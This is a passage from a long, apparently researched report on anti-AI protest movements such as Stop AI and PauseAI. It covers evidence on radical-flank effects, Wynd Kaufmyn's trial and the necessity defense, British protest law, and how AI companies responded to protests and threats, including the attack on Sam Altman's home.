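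The United Nations climate conference COP27 took place at the same time and may explain much of the rest, since people who followed it could have learned more about both groups. Social Change Lab replies that more exposure to climate news should also have made these people more supportive of climate policies, and it found no such link. The reply is reasonable, but a survey without a control group can't rule out other explanations. The survey also asked about both groups together, which may have drawn attention to the contrast between them.

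In Germany, the flank effect depended on people's politics and faded quickly. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 2,376 news articles and about 225,000 reader comments from eight German outlets. It examined how coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, affected attitudes to Fridays for Future, which held authorized demonstrations. Over 30 days, more coverage of Last Generation was associated with friendlier articles about Fridays for Future and friendlier comments on left-leaning sites, but more hostile comments on right-leaning ones. The same pattern did not appear over longer periods. People who comment on news articles are not representative of the public.

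### Support for the cause

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) looks at votes instead of attitudes. It finds that counties near nonviolent Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 gave Democratic presidential candidates 1.6 to 2.5 percent more of the vote. To isolate the effect of the violent protests of 1968, Wasow used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise change how they vote months later. He estimated that the violence moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, probably enough to decide that year's election.

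Many of the nonviolent protesters Wasow studied broke the law, so his results are a warning against violence more than against civil disobedience. He found that nonviolent protest had the most influence when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. Stop AI is unlikely to benefit in the same way, because the police have mostly led its members away peacefully.

Just Stop Oil was very unpopular, but it does not seem to have turned the British public against climate action. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) reports that only 16 percent of the public viewed the group favorably, while concern about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign. Support for the group's demand, a ban on new oil and gas licenses, fell in mid-2023 but had recovered by February 2025. The paper attributes the dip mainly to the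 Conservative government's arguments for new licenses, because most of the voters who changed their minds were Conservatives and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted. But ministers used the group to make their case, so it may have contributed indirectly to the dip.

*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* found that concern about climate change in Germany rose after protests, and rose most when the public was not yet widely aware of the problem. It found no backlash against confrontational tactics.

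The table compares the findings on three outcomes. A dash means there is no result to compare.

| Study | Disruptive group | Its cause | Moderate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Activist’s Dilemma*, 2020 | Lost support | Lost support in five of six experiments | – |
| Wasow, 2020 | – | Gained votes near nonviolent protests, lost them after violence | – |
| Simpson and colleagues, 2022 | Lost support | No loss found | Small gain |
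| Social Change Lab, 2022 | – | No clear effect | Small gain |
| Dasch and colleagues | Lost support in one of two studies | – | Gain in one of two studies |
| Nylund and colleagues, 2025 | Lost support | No loss found | – |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Lost support | Lost support | No gain |
| Berglund and colleagues, 2026 | Unpopular | No lasting change | – |
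| Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026 | – | – | Brief gains and losses, depending on politics |

Many of these findings are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Someone can dislike the man who chained OpenAI's door, still want AI development to slow down, and think more highly of PauseAI because it stays on the sidewalk.

The results for the cause itself do conflict. Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments capture the annoyance people feel when they first hear about an unfamiliar group, while surveys of real campaigns include people who have got used to the protests. This can't be the whole explanation, because two of the experiments also found no loss. The researchers also asked different questions. Simpson and colleagues, for example, asked whether participants would eat less meat, and people may be slower to change their eating habits than their opinion of a movement.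 The studies that found no loss may also have missed a small one.

### Polls about AI and about the people who protest it

Most polls on AI measure whether people are worried about it, so they provide little evidence of how the public reacts to protesters. For example, most Americans already wanted slower AI development in 2023, a year before Stop AI existed, so its blockades can't have produced that majority.

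Two newer studies are about which concerns might bring people into a movement. Social Change Lab research seen by Transformer found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public view AI as a threat. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) uses surveys from five countries to argue that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. It identifies two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians," as more receptive to this message and more likely to take civic action. Both studies support using demands like QuitGPT's over warnings of extinction. But people who say they might take civic action may still dislike a blockade.

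People judge a familiar group differently from protest in general, so a useful poll would have to name both the group and what it did. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked what punishment suited "non-violent but disruptive protest, such as blocking a road," and only 29 percent chose prison. In a separate survey the next year, most people welcomed the harsh sentences courts had given Just Stop Oil activists.

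An experiment could test the effect of AI protests directly. Half the participants would read about Stop AI blocking Anthropic's entrance, and the other half about Stop AI holding a lawful rally there. Everyone would then read the same description of PauseAI and say how much they supported each group and a pause in AI development. The researchers would need about 1,650 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a flank effect as small as the one in the climate experiment, so a poll of a few hundred could easily miss it.

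### Reactions among AI safety advocates

Prominent AI safety advocates have been more willing to join lawful rallies than to endorse blockades. Nate Soares, Daniel Kokotajlo and Oliver Habryka all spoke at rallies in 2026, but this does not imply that they support breaking the law. Stuart Russell and David Krueger came closer to defending civil disobedience when they spoke up for Wynd Kaufmyn. PauseAI still rejects civil disobedience, partly to protect its credibility.

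Some critics on the movement's forums worry about the negative flank effect. One argued that people are already wary of a crowd protesting something strange to them, and that an AI company could exploit this by paying for articles that link PauseAI to vandals. The groups' similar names might make this easier. A commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* argued that PauseAI and PauseAI US share a reputation because they share a name, whatever disclaimers they issue. Casual readers could also confuse PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race.

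Another critic thought blockades were premature because scientists have not reached a consensus on AI risk, as they have on climate change. They likened blocking an AI company's office to holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-19th century, and expected passersby to see only a caricature of a doomsayer. The comparison has weakened since the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for help slowing AI down, but a scientific consensus would still make it easier for protesters to explain themselves to strangers.

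A writer who supports PauseAI argued that people who say they back a cause but can't stand its protesters have still endorsed the cause, which is what matters. This is a fair point about Just Stop Oil, but those people may have backed the cause before the protest. The writer also said that PauseAI does not use disruptive civil disobedience. Another supporter, based on experience handing out flyers, wrote that most people already dislike AI and that the main obstacle is their belief that nothing can stop it. If so, showing that protesters can win something matters more than persuading people that AI is dangerous.

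Some AI safety advocates also fear that researchers who protest will lose their authority. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* describes a large experiment in which participants read about protests against oil and gas drilling. Scientists who joined the protests seemed no less credible to participants than scientists who only endorsed them, but neither group did much to increase support for climate policies. Former AI researchers may therefore lose little credibility by speaking at a rally, though their expertise may also impress the audience less than organizers hope.

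### How well the climate results apply to AI

AI protesters are much less familiar than Just Stop Oil, which 92 percent of respondents said they had heard of by the end of the M25 campaign. A flank effect depends on people knowing about both a radical group and a moderate one. Social Change Lab itself cautions that the effect may work best in large movements, where people can easily tell radical and moderate groups apart. Few people are likely to know that Stop AI and PauseAI have different rules, so the M25 result is weak evidence that Stop AI helps PauseAI.

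For the same reason, experiments with invented groups may be a better guide to how people react to AI protests than surveys about famous groups. Someone reading about Stop AI for the first time is in much the same position as a participant in those experiments, which suggests that the first reaction to a blockade will usually be negative.

Blocking an AI company's office should provoke a milder public reaction than blocking a motorway, because it mainly affects the company and its staff rather than drivers who have no part in the dispute. *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss*, by Social Change Lab, found no loss of support for climate policies after Just Stop Oil's protests in April 2022, based on three polls that month of about 2,000 people each. Social Change Lab suspects that this was partly because the group blocked oil depots and disrupted ordinary people less.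 But the public also has less reason to notice a protest that bothers nobody outside the company.

Being little known might even be an advantage for a movement. Feinberg suggests in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) that a little-known movement could start with extreme action to get attention and become more moderate later. The German finding that protests raised concern most when fewer people were aware of the problem is consistent with this. Neither shows whether Stop AI could shed its reputation afterward. The chance to introduce the issue may also have largely passed, since by late 2026 AI risk was in the news almost every week.

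*Go Mobilize*, an essay on lessons from the campaign against GM crops, notes that small AI protests have received far more coverage than their size would suggest. Certain events quickly shifted public opinion on GM crops and were crucial to Europe's turn toward regulation, but the essay says it is unclear whether AI will have similar ones. It identifies the lack of political allies as the main obstacle for AI protests. That obstacle has shrunk since Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause.

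AI is also a less partisan issue than climate change. In Britain, 33 percent of Labour voters but only 4 percent of Conservatives had a favorable view of Just Stop Oil. American politicians have not divided as clearly along party lines over AI, as the Senate's 99-to-1 vote on state AI laws showed. AI protesters may therefore face less automatic hostility from one side, but they also have no party whose voters will defend them out of loyalty.

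The most useful lesson for Stop AI may be that people can know a protest group's name without knowing its demand. In July 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked 250 people what Just Stop Oil wanted. Although 83 percent had heard of the group, only 17 people described its demand reasonably accurately. The rest did not know that it opposed new oil and gas projects rather than all use of fossil fuels. Stop AI says it does not necessarily want to ban all AI, but people who know only its name could easily think it does. That would hurt the group, because in the animal rights experiment a radical demand reduced support for a group about twice as much as radical tactics did.

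## Arrests, trials and the necessity defense

By early December 2026, Wynd Kaufmyn was the only person known to have stood trial for blockading an AI company. A San Francisco jury convicted her, and she spent a week in jail. She had hoped to win with the necessity defense, the claim that a crime was justified because it was needed to prevent a greater, imminent harm. American judges seldom let protesters use this defense, and an AI blockade fits its requirements poorly.

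### From a citation to a jail cell

Police cited Kaufmyn and other protesters at OpenAI's door on February 22, 2025, according to the San Francisco District Attorney. In other accounts, police arrested her. Both can be true, because California police usually release people arrested for misdemeanors with a citation ordering them to appear in court.

The District Attorney charged Kaufmyn with four misdemeanors.

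| Charge | Penal Code section | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with a business | 602.1(a) | Guilty, but the judge later dismissed it |
| Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business | 602(k) | Guilty |
| Unlawful assembly | 407 | Guilty |
| Refusing to disperse at a riot | 409 | Guilty |

Although the last charge mentions a riot, Section 409 also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police order them to leave, and reports of the blockade describe a sit-in.

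On November 3, 2025, a member of the defense team walked on stage at a public talk and served Sam Altman with a subpoena to testify. A judge quashed it in December. Altman had not witnessed the blockade, so his testimony would have mattered mainly for the necessity defense. Kaufmyn gave his earlier remark that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us" as one of her reasons for blocking the door. When her trial began in 2026, she told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to reissue the subpoena if the judge allowed the necessity defense.

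Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. He told the jury how hard it is to guarantee that future AI systems will be safe, according to IBTimes UK. In a separate case, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, a federal judge limited what Russell could say about extinction. "He can testify to the risks I've found credible," she told Musk's lawyer, as quoted in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. Kaufmyn's defense depended on the danger from AI, whereas Musk accused his former partners of looting a nonprofit, which a jury could decide without knowing whether AI might kill everyone.

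The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on June 9, 2026. Kaufmyn said it surprised her, given Russell's testimony, and "made me disappointed in humans." Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count "because of first amendment issues," Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, told Gazetteer SF. The statute behind that count exempts activity protected by the state or federal constitution, which may be why the judge dismissed it but not the trespass count. Only three of the four convictions stood, though some reports in August still listed all four.

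Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. Begert sentenced her to 14 days, but she had to serve only seven because each day in jail counted as two. She also owed fines and fees, which she could settle with 128 hours of community service. Begert also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

She surrendered on August 14, the day after her 69th birthday, which is why reports of the verdict give her age as 68. IBTimes UK reported that she had served short spells in jail over several decades for protests about nuclear weapons, Nicaragua, Western Sahara and Palestine.

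Mishaan said in June that she would challenge the stay-away order at the next court date, but there is no report of the outcome or of an appeal against the convictions. California gives misdemeanor defendants 30 days to appeal, so Kaufmyn would have had to file by about late July.

The penalty could have been higher. Zoe Rosenberg, another California activist, took four chickens from a Perdue Farms poultry plant and argued that she was rescuing them from cruelty. Fortune (2025) reported that a jury convicted her of felony conspiracy, trespassing and other charges, and that she received 90 days in jail. California prosecutors can charge an agreement to commit even a misdemeanor as a felony. Stop AI's members plan their blockades together and announce some of them in advance, so they could also be charged with felony conspiracy.

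### The cases still open

| Who | What for | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter | Three blockades at OpenAI, September and October 2024 | Awaiting trial in December 2025; no reported verdict |
| Reichstadter | Returning to OpenAI despite a court order, December 2025 | Held without bond at first; free by Kaufmyn's trial |
| 13 students | Occupying the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office, August 2026 | Arrested for unlawful entry; no reported outcome |
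| Reichstadter and three others | Sit-in at Anthropic, November 2026 | Cited and given a court date |
| Four people in New York | Sit-in at Nasdaq, November 2026 | Arrested; no reported charges |

Kirchner and Reichstadter, who also planned to argue necessity, were originally due in court on January 6, 2025, though Stop AI expected a delay of a few weeks. Gazetteer SF called Kaufmyn the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, so their trial had not taken place when hers began. Kirchner has been missing since late 2025, which makes a joint trial unlikely for now.

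Reichstadter faces the greatest risk of the people in the table. A judge sentencing him for one blockade could consider that he kept returning, and he was arrested at Anthropic while the older charges were apparently unresolved.

San Francisco police arrested the four protesters at Anthropic at the request of the building's owner, according to KTVU. Protesters can therefore be arrested even if the company they are targeting would prefer to ignore them. Police would not confirm the charges the next day because they were still investigating, Focal News reported. Kaufmyn's case took more than 15 months from citation to verdict. At that pace, anyone tried over the November protests would get a verdict in early 2028.

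The Washington students may never get to argue their case to a jury. Unlawful entry in the District of Columbia carries at most 180 days in jail, and defendants there generally have a right to a jury only when the maximum is longer. California gives defendants that right for any misdemeanor. The difference matters to activists who see a trial as a chance to warn ordinary citizens about AI. The necessity defense was also of little use to the students, because their complaints were about jobs, drinking water and OpenAI's political influence. Common Dreams' *Stop Stealing Our Future* (2026) quotes Raya Gupta, a student organizer who attended the protest, as saying that failing to act now "puts our futures in great jeopardy," but a court would expect a far more specific emergency.

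### Whether Kaufmyn's jury considered necessity

In California, the judge instructs jurors on a defense such as necessity only if there is enough evidence to support every part of it. Without the instruction, jurors may hear about the danger of AI but cannot acquit on the basis of necessity, and have to decide only whether the defendant trespassed.

David Krueger said that the jury "rejected" her necessity defense, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. IBTimes UK also wrote that jurors rejected her argument. Neither statement establishes that the judge instructed the jury on necessity, because people often say that a jury rejected an argument when they mean that it convicted the person who made it. The District Attorney's announcement does not mention necessity.

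Russell's testimony suggests that the judge admitted at least some of the evidence on necessity, since an AI researcher's testimony would have little bearing on whether Kaufmyn had sat in front of a door. But a judge can admit such evidence and still decline to instruct the jury on necessity. In January 2016, a judge in Washington State let climate experts testify for five activists who had blocked an oil train, then refused to let the jury consider necessity because the five had not shown that they lacked legal alternatives.

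Published accounts therefore do not establish whether the jurors received the instruction. Settling that would require the written instructions or the trial transcript. If the jurors did receive it, they decided that Kaufmyn had failed to prove at least one part of the defense, but they could still have agreed with her that AI might cause human extinction.

### California's six requirements

California's standard jury instruction on necessity, CALCRIM 3403, has six requirements. The defendant has to prove all of them, but only has to show that each is more likely true than not. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which the prosecution has to meet.

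| The defendant must prove that | Applied to an AI blockade |
|---|---|
| They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | Hard. Extinction is bad enough, but it may be years away or never happen |
| They had no adequate legal alternative | Hard. Lawful protest was possible a few feet away |
| They did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided | Fairly easy, although a chained door could trap people in a fire |
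| They actually believed the act was necessary | Easy for someone willing to go to jail |
| A reasonable person would have believed it too | Hard. The person must think that blocking the door would help |
| They did not substantially contribute to the emergency | Easy for most protesters, harder for someone who had helped build the models |

Courts usually take an emergency to mean a threat that leaves no time to call for help. Kaufmyn spoke of a credible risk within one to three years. Stop AI had also announced the blockade beforehand, which makes it look less like a response to an emergency. In an animal rescue case, a judge ruled that when someone claims an immediate danger, "there is some inherent conflict with affirmatively organizing an event to combat it," according to the transcript in the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025).

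Protesters can answer that the time left to act matters more than the time until the harm. Suppose a dam will burst in two years, but engineers can repair it only this month. Someone who breaks into the control room now to start the repair is acting at the last possible moment, even though the flood is far off. The Model Penal Code, a set of model criminal laws that many American states have drawn on, does not require the harm to be imminent. But Kaufmyn would still have had to show that February 2025 was close to the last chance to stop dangerous AI, and Stop AI was still trying to prevent it in November 2026.

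**Legal alternatives.** The protesters could have kept protesting from the sidewalk or lobbied legislators, as Kaufmyn began to do in 2026. The defense could reply that these alternatives were not "adequate," because years of lawful protest had not produced a pause and Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 five months before the blockade. But courts tend to count a political campaign as an alternative even when it is losing. The legislature was also still pursuing AI safety legislation, and passed SB 53, a weaker law, seven months after the blockade.

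The instruction does not list causation separately, but an act that can't prevent the harm is hard to call necessary. Russell could help persuade jurors that a reasonable person would fear advanced AI, but he could do much less to persuade them that a padlock on an office door would stop it, particularly on a Saturday, when the office was closed.

The necessity defense covers someone who breaks a law to prevent a particular harm. A protester might argue that even a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction justifies a trespass, since a blockade that lowered the risk by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, out of roughly eight billion people. But a jury has no way to check a claim about one chance in a billion, and the same argument could justify almost any crime if the feared disaster were large enough.

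California courts have also refused the necessity defense to people who blocked abortion clinics, ruling that nobody can use it to justify interfering with another person's constitutional rights (*People v. Garziano*, 1991). Training an AI model is not a recognized constitutional right, so that ruling would not automatically rule out the defense for people protesting against AI companies. But it suggests that judges will be reluctant to let juries excuse a blockade of a lawful business.

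### The federal rule and the climate cases

Federal courts in California are stricter about the necessity defense than the state's courts. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that necessity is never a defense for indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest. The defendants had chanted, splashed fake blood around a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and refused to leave, in protest at American policy in El Salvador. Their disobedience was indirect because they did not object to the law against obstructing a tax office, whereas a Black customer who sat at a segregated lunch counter was breaking the rule being protested.

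Stop AI's blockades are indirect by this definition, because the group does not object to laws against trespassing. It could reply that it was obstructing the dangerous work itself, but the court's reasons mostly count against it. The judges said that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted can't count as a legal harm, that a protest of this kind can't stop the harm unless someone else decides to act, and that Congress can always change course. The first reason applies poorly to Stop AI, since Congress never voted to build superintelligence. The other two apply to blocking an AI company's office as much as to protesting at a tax office.

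*Schoon* did not bind the state court that tried Kaufmyn. It would apply if federal prosecutors charged AI protesters in California, for example after a sit-in at a federal building.

In New York, a jury can consider a justification defense only if the judge first decides that the facts the defendant claims would amount to one. In 1991, the state's highest court refused the defense to people who had occupied a congressman's office over American policy in Nicaragua. The four people arrested at Nasdaq would have to distinguish their sit-in from that one, and their complaints about pension money would make that harder.

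Climate activists have had more success than the Tucson protesters, but mostly in getting permission to make the argument.

| Case | Ruling on necessity | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five activists who blocked an oil train, Washington State, 2016 | Evidence allowed, instruction refused | Guilty of trespass, not guilty of obstructing a train |
| Michael Foster, who closed a pipeline valve, North Dakota, 2017 | Refused | Convicted; a three-year sentence with two years deferred |
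| Pipeline protesters in Boston, 2018 | Accepted | Judge found 13 people not responsible |
| Pipeline activists in Minnesota, 2018 | Allowed | Judge acquitted them for lack of evidence of damage, before they could argue it |
| Ken Ward, who closed a pipeline valve, Washington State, 2019 | Refused at trial | Appeals court overturned his conviction |
| George Taylor, a pastor who blocked trains, Washington State, 2021 | Allowed by the state supreme court | Free to argue it at trial |

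The Boston protesters had the clearest win, but prosecutors had already reduced their charges to civil infractions, so they did not face a jury or jail. In Minnesota, the necessity defense played no part in the acquittal.

The Washington State cases are the most useful to AI protesters. Taylor had written to officials and tried other lawful means, and the court did not reject the necessity defense simply because those options existed. California judges don't have to follow Washington rulings, but they can find them persuasive. Ward's case also illustrates the former law clerk's point about precedent. Ward lost, appealed and won a ruling that other defendants could cite, whereas an acquittal of Kaufmyn would not have bound any later court.

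The climate activists also had better facts. Ward and Foster each stopped the flow of oil in a pipeline for a few hours, so they could point to the oil that did not flow during that time. Scientists largely agree about how burning oil warms the planet. Kaufmyn could not point to any model that OpenAI failed to train because of the chain, and experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

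### What a blockade would risk in Britain

AI protests in Britain have mostly been marches, rallies and fasts, and have led to no known prosecutions. Someone who blockaded Google DeepMind's London office would face different laws from the protesters who blockaded OpenAI.

The most likely charge is aggravated trespass (trespassing to obstruct a lawful activity), which carries up to three months in prison. In 2023 Parliament also made "locking on" a crime, with a maximum sentence of six months. It covers people who attach themselves or an object to something in a way that causes, or could cause, serious disruption. A chain through door handles could qualify, although a lawyer might question whether it seriously disrupts an office that is closed for the weekend. Magistrates try both offenses without a jury.

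Public nuisance is a far more serious charge. A 2022 law set the maximum sentence at ten years, and prosecutors have used it against people who planned a disruption as well as those who carried it out. A judge gave Roger Hallam, a co-founder of Just Stop Oil, five years for helping to plan the motorway protests of November 2022, though Index on Censorship points out that he did not take part in them. The Court of Appeal later cut his sentence to four years, still about 100 times Kaufmyn's 14 days. The Guardian's *Four Just Stop Oil activists jailed over Manchester airport plot* (2025) describes activists who went to prison for conspiracy. They were carrying bolt cutters, angle grinders and glue when police arrested them near the airport, before they could disrupt it.

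These cases involved motorways and an airport, where a protest can delay thousands of people. Blocking an office door would probably bring a much lighter sentence. But British judges have also given harsh sentences when a protest delayed hardly anyone. Of two activists who threw soup at the glass over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*, one received two years and the other 20 months for criminal damage, according to Index on Censorship (2024). One of them, Anna Holland, told Prospect that prison makes it easier for the public to sympathize with activists: "It turns us into people." The polling on Just Stop Oil suggests otherwise, since most respondents welcomed the harsh sentences.

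English law gives protesters less room to argue necessity than California law does. The nearest equivalent, duress of circumstances, covers people who break the law to avoid an imminent threat of death or serious injury to themselves or someone they are responsible for. Climate activists charged with criminal damage used to argue instead that the property's owners would have consented if they had understood the climate crisis. The Court of Appeal largely ruled out that defense in 2024.

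Juries can still acquit for their own reasons. In 2021, a jury cleared six Extinction Rebellion members of damaging Shell's London headquarters, although the judge had told jurors that a moral justification was not a lawful excuse. But protesters charged only with locking on or aggravated trespass would be tried without a jury.

Companies and public bodies in Britain also use civil injunctions, which can ban people from a site, sometimes without naming them. One activist had to pay £22,000 for breaching an order that kept her off the M25, and another could not renew her house insurance because of proceedings against her, according to Index on Censorship's *Just Stop Oil climate protests feel the chill*. An injunction resembles Kaufmyn's 20-yard order, but a company can seek one before anyone has committed a crime.

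## How the companies responded

AI companies have mostly let landlords, police and courts deal with protesters, and seldom reply publicly. Their clearest change has been to tighten security, in response to threats of violence as well as protests.

### Silence and public statements

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind replied to the hunger strikers of September 2025 during their fasts. A year later, when Stop AI sang outside Anthropic two days before the company's shares began trading, Anthropic did not immediately reply to KALW's request for comment.

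Executives have discussed the protesters' concerns with others rather than with the protesters themselves. Demis Hassabis talked about a pause with a journalist, and Anthropic described catastrophic risks to investors. In August 2026, Dario Amodei wrote on X that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main cause. Daniel Boguslaw quotes the post in an investigation of Anthropic's security for The American Prospect, a political magazine. If Amodei is right about trust, the company did not help by ignoring a man who spent 30 days at Anthropic's door asking for an explanation.

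Private contact between staff and protesters is hard to trace. The main evidence is Michaël Trazzi's claim that some DeepMind employees supported his protest internally, which suggests sympathy among staff but not talks with the company.

### Companies, landlords and police

Protesters often blame the company for an arrest outside its office, but the company may not have asked for it.

| Protest | Company | Building's owner | Police and courts |
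|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI blockade, February 2025 | Called 911 | No reported role | Police offered the protesters the sidewalk, then made arrests and cut the chain. Prosecutors took Wynd Kaufmyn to trial |
| Occupation at OpenAI's Washington office, August 2026 | No reported role | No reported role | Police cleared the lobby and arrested 13 people |
| Anthropic sit-in, November 2026 | No reported role in the arrests | Asked police to make the arrests | Police arrested four people |

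Private guards also asked the protesters at Anthropic to leave, but it is unclear whether the guards worked for the company or its landlord. A landlord has its own reasons to clear a doorway, such as safety and liability, so its request to the police doesn't show what Anthropic wanted. Having the landlord make the request may still suit a company that doesn't want to be seen having its critics arrested.

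OpenAI's 911 call in 2025 is easier to interpret because protesters had chained its front door. But the call did not commit the company to a prosecution, which was the district attorney's decision.

### Sam Kirchner and the OpenAI lockdown

In November 2025, Stop AI expelled Sam Kirchner, one of its co-founders, after another leader said Kirchner had punched him during a disagreement about the organization. Kirchner disappeared within days. Other members feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the police and the company.

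OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. It reportedly told employees to take off their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

Any company that received such a warning would take precautions, so the lockdown is not evidence that Kirchner planned an attack. Stop AI had promised to condemn members who turned violent, and it went further by reporting one of its founders to the company it had been blockading. The warning brought the group damaging publicity. It also gave OpenAI information that its own guards might not have had, since activists are likely to notice a change in a colleague before a company does.

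### The attacks on Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home. Guards put out the fire, and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He told security staff he had come "to burn it down and kill anyone inside," according to the criminal complaint (Fortune, 2026). Police recovered incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document opposing AI. Prosecutors say he was carrying the names and addresses of AI executives.

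Police booked Moreno-Gama on suspicion of attempted murder, arson, possession or manufacture of an incendiary device, and other offenses. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*. He also faces federal charges. US attorney Craig Missakian promised to treat the attack as "an act of domestic terrorism," according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

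In July, his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but that the defense was not seeking it at that stage. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19.

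Moreno-Gama had written online about human extinction, but his known link to organized protest is slight. PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A moderator replied that the group would ban him if he called for violence, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). Someone urging people to join a lawful march could have written the same message, so a moderator may have little to go on.

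PauseAI banned him after the attack and wished Altman and his family safety. "Violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for," it said. A moderator had begun deleting his messages, as the group normally does after a ban, but stopped when they realized investigators might need them. The Decoder does not quote a response from Stop AI.

PauseAI also warned that people with no peaceful way to act on their fears are more likely to act alone. That is a reasonable argument for letting people protest, but access to a peaceful group is not enough to prevent violence. Moreno-Gama had found such a group two years before he allegedly attacked Altman's home.

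Altman replied in a blog post before reporters had identified a suspect. He published a photograph of his husband and baby, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He linked the attack to a critical New Yorker profile that he called "incendiary," a word he later withdrew. He accepted that fear of AI was justified and asked for "fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally." He also called for a "society-wide response" to the dangers and for sharing the technology widely, but did not offer to pause AI development.

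The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, made a similar appeal, asking the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Her appeal could apply to Altman as well as to protesters, since his own "lights out" remark is just as alarming. People can repeat a warning like that without wanting anyone hurt.

At 1:40 a.m. on Sunday, April 12, a car stopped outside Altman's house and a passenger appeared to fire a shot. Thubron reported in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire* that police arrested two people, seized three firearms and booked the pair for negligent discharge, an offense that does not require intent to hurt anyone. Their motive is unknown, and there is no established link to AI, protest or the firebombing.

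### More guards and more threats

Three days after the apparent shooting, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby. He showed a guard an envelope with an executive's name on it and said the executive was "going to be killed." He said he needed to warn someone. By July, Anthropic had round-the-clock security, according to Entrepreneur's *As Threats Against AI Executives Surge, Tech Giants Are Beefing Up Security*.

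Anthropic had started building up its security before the April attacks. In November 2025 it was advertising for a Protective Intelligence Specialist to search social media and the dark web for threats, investigate "persons of interest" and develop ties with police. The ad does not mention activism.

Many of the threats had little to do with protest. According to police records seen by The Wall Street Journal, one man who wrote to Anthropic about bringing a pistol to its office wanted a refund. Another threatened employees' children over what he claimed was the theft of his work. He later said he did not want to harm anyone.

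Liferaft, which sells internet threat monitoring, told the newspaper that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centers combined grew sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. Liferaft benefits if companies are worried about such threats.

Spending on bodyguards was rising before 2026, so the attacks on Altman's home can't explain the whole increase in security across the industry. About 38 percent of technology companies in the S&P 500 disclosed spending on executive protection in 2025, up from 27 percent in 2021.

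### The reported monitoring of activists

On September 10, 2026, the technology news site Cybernews published *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, which reported that the company lists activism as a "global threat" (Krištopaitytė, 2026). The day before, Boguslaw had published his investigation, based on job ads and a podcast interview with Anthropic security managers. Anthropic did not respond to his request for comment.

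Anthropic's job ads support part of the claim. In an ad for an *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, which was online in June 2026, the company sought someone to "identify, assess, and track global threats," including terrorism, crime, activism, foreign espionage and insider threats. The job covers risks to the organization as a whole, while a separate team assesses individuals and groups who might endanger staff. In a later ad quoted by Boguslaw, Anthropic went further and sought "deep-dive research" on particular "threats, actors, and events."

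| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic tracks activism as a possible threat | Its own job ads |
| Anthropic gets early warning of some protests | A security manager's account in the podcast |
| Anthropic tracks people whose behavior worries it | Its statement to The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic has built software to follow anti-AI activists | Neither the ads nor the quoted interview describes any |

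The early warnings come from Samdesk, an outside company that sells alerts about risks. Keon Ellison, who manages Anthropic's security operations center, said in the podcast that Samdesk once gave about an hour's notice that a protest would start earlier than planned. Anthropic then sent an executive by another route to a hotel's service entrance. In the passages quoted, Ellison did not say what the protest was about, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was watching its own critics.

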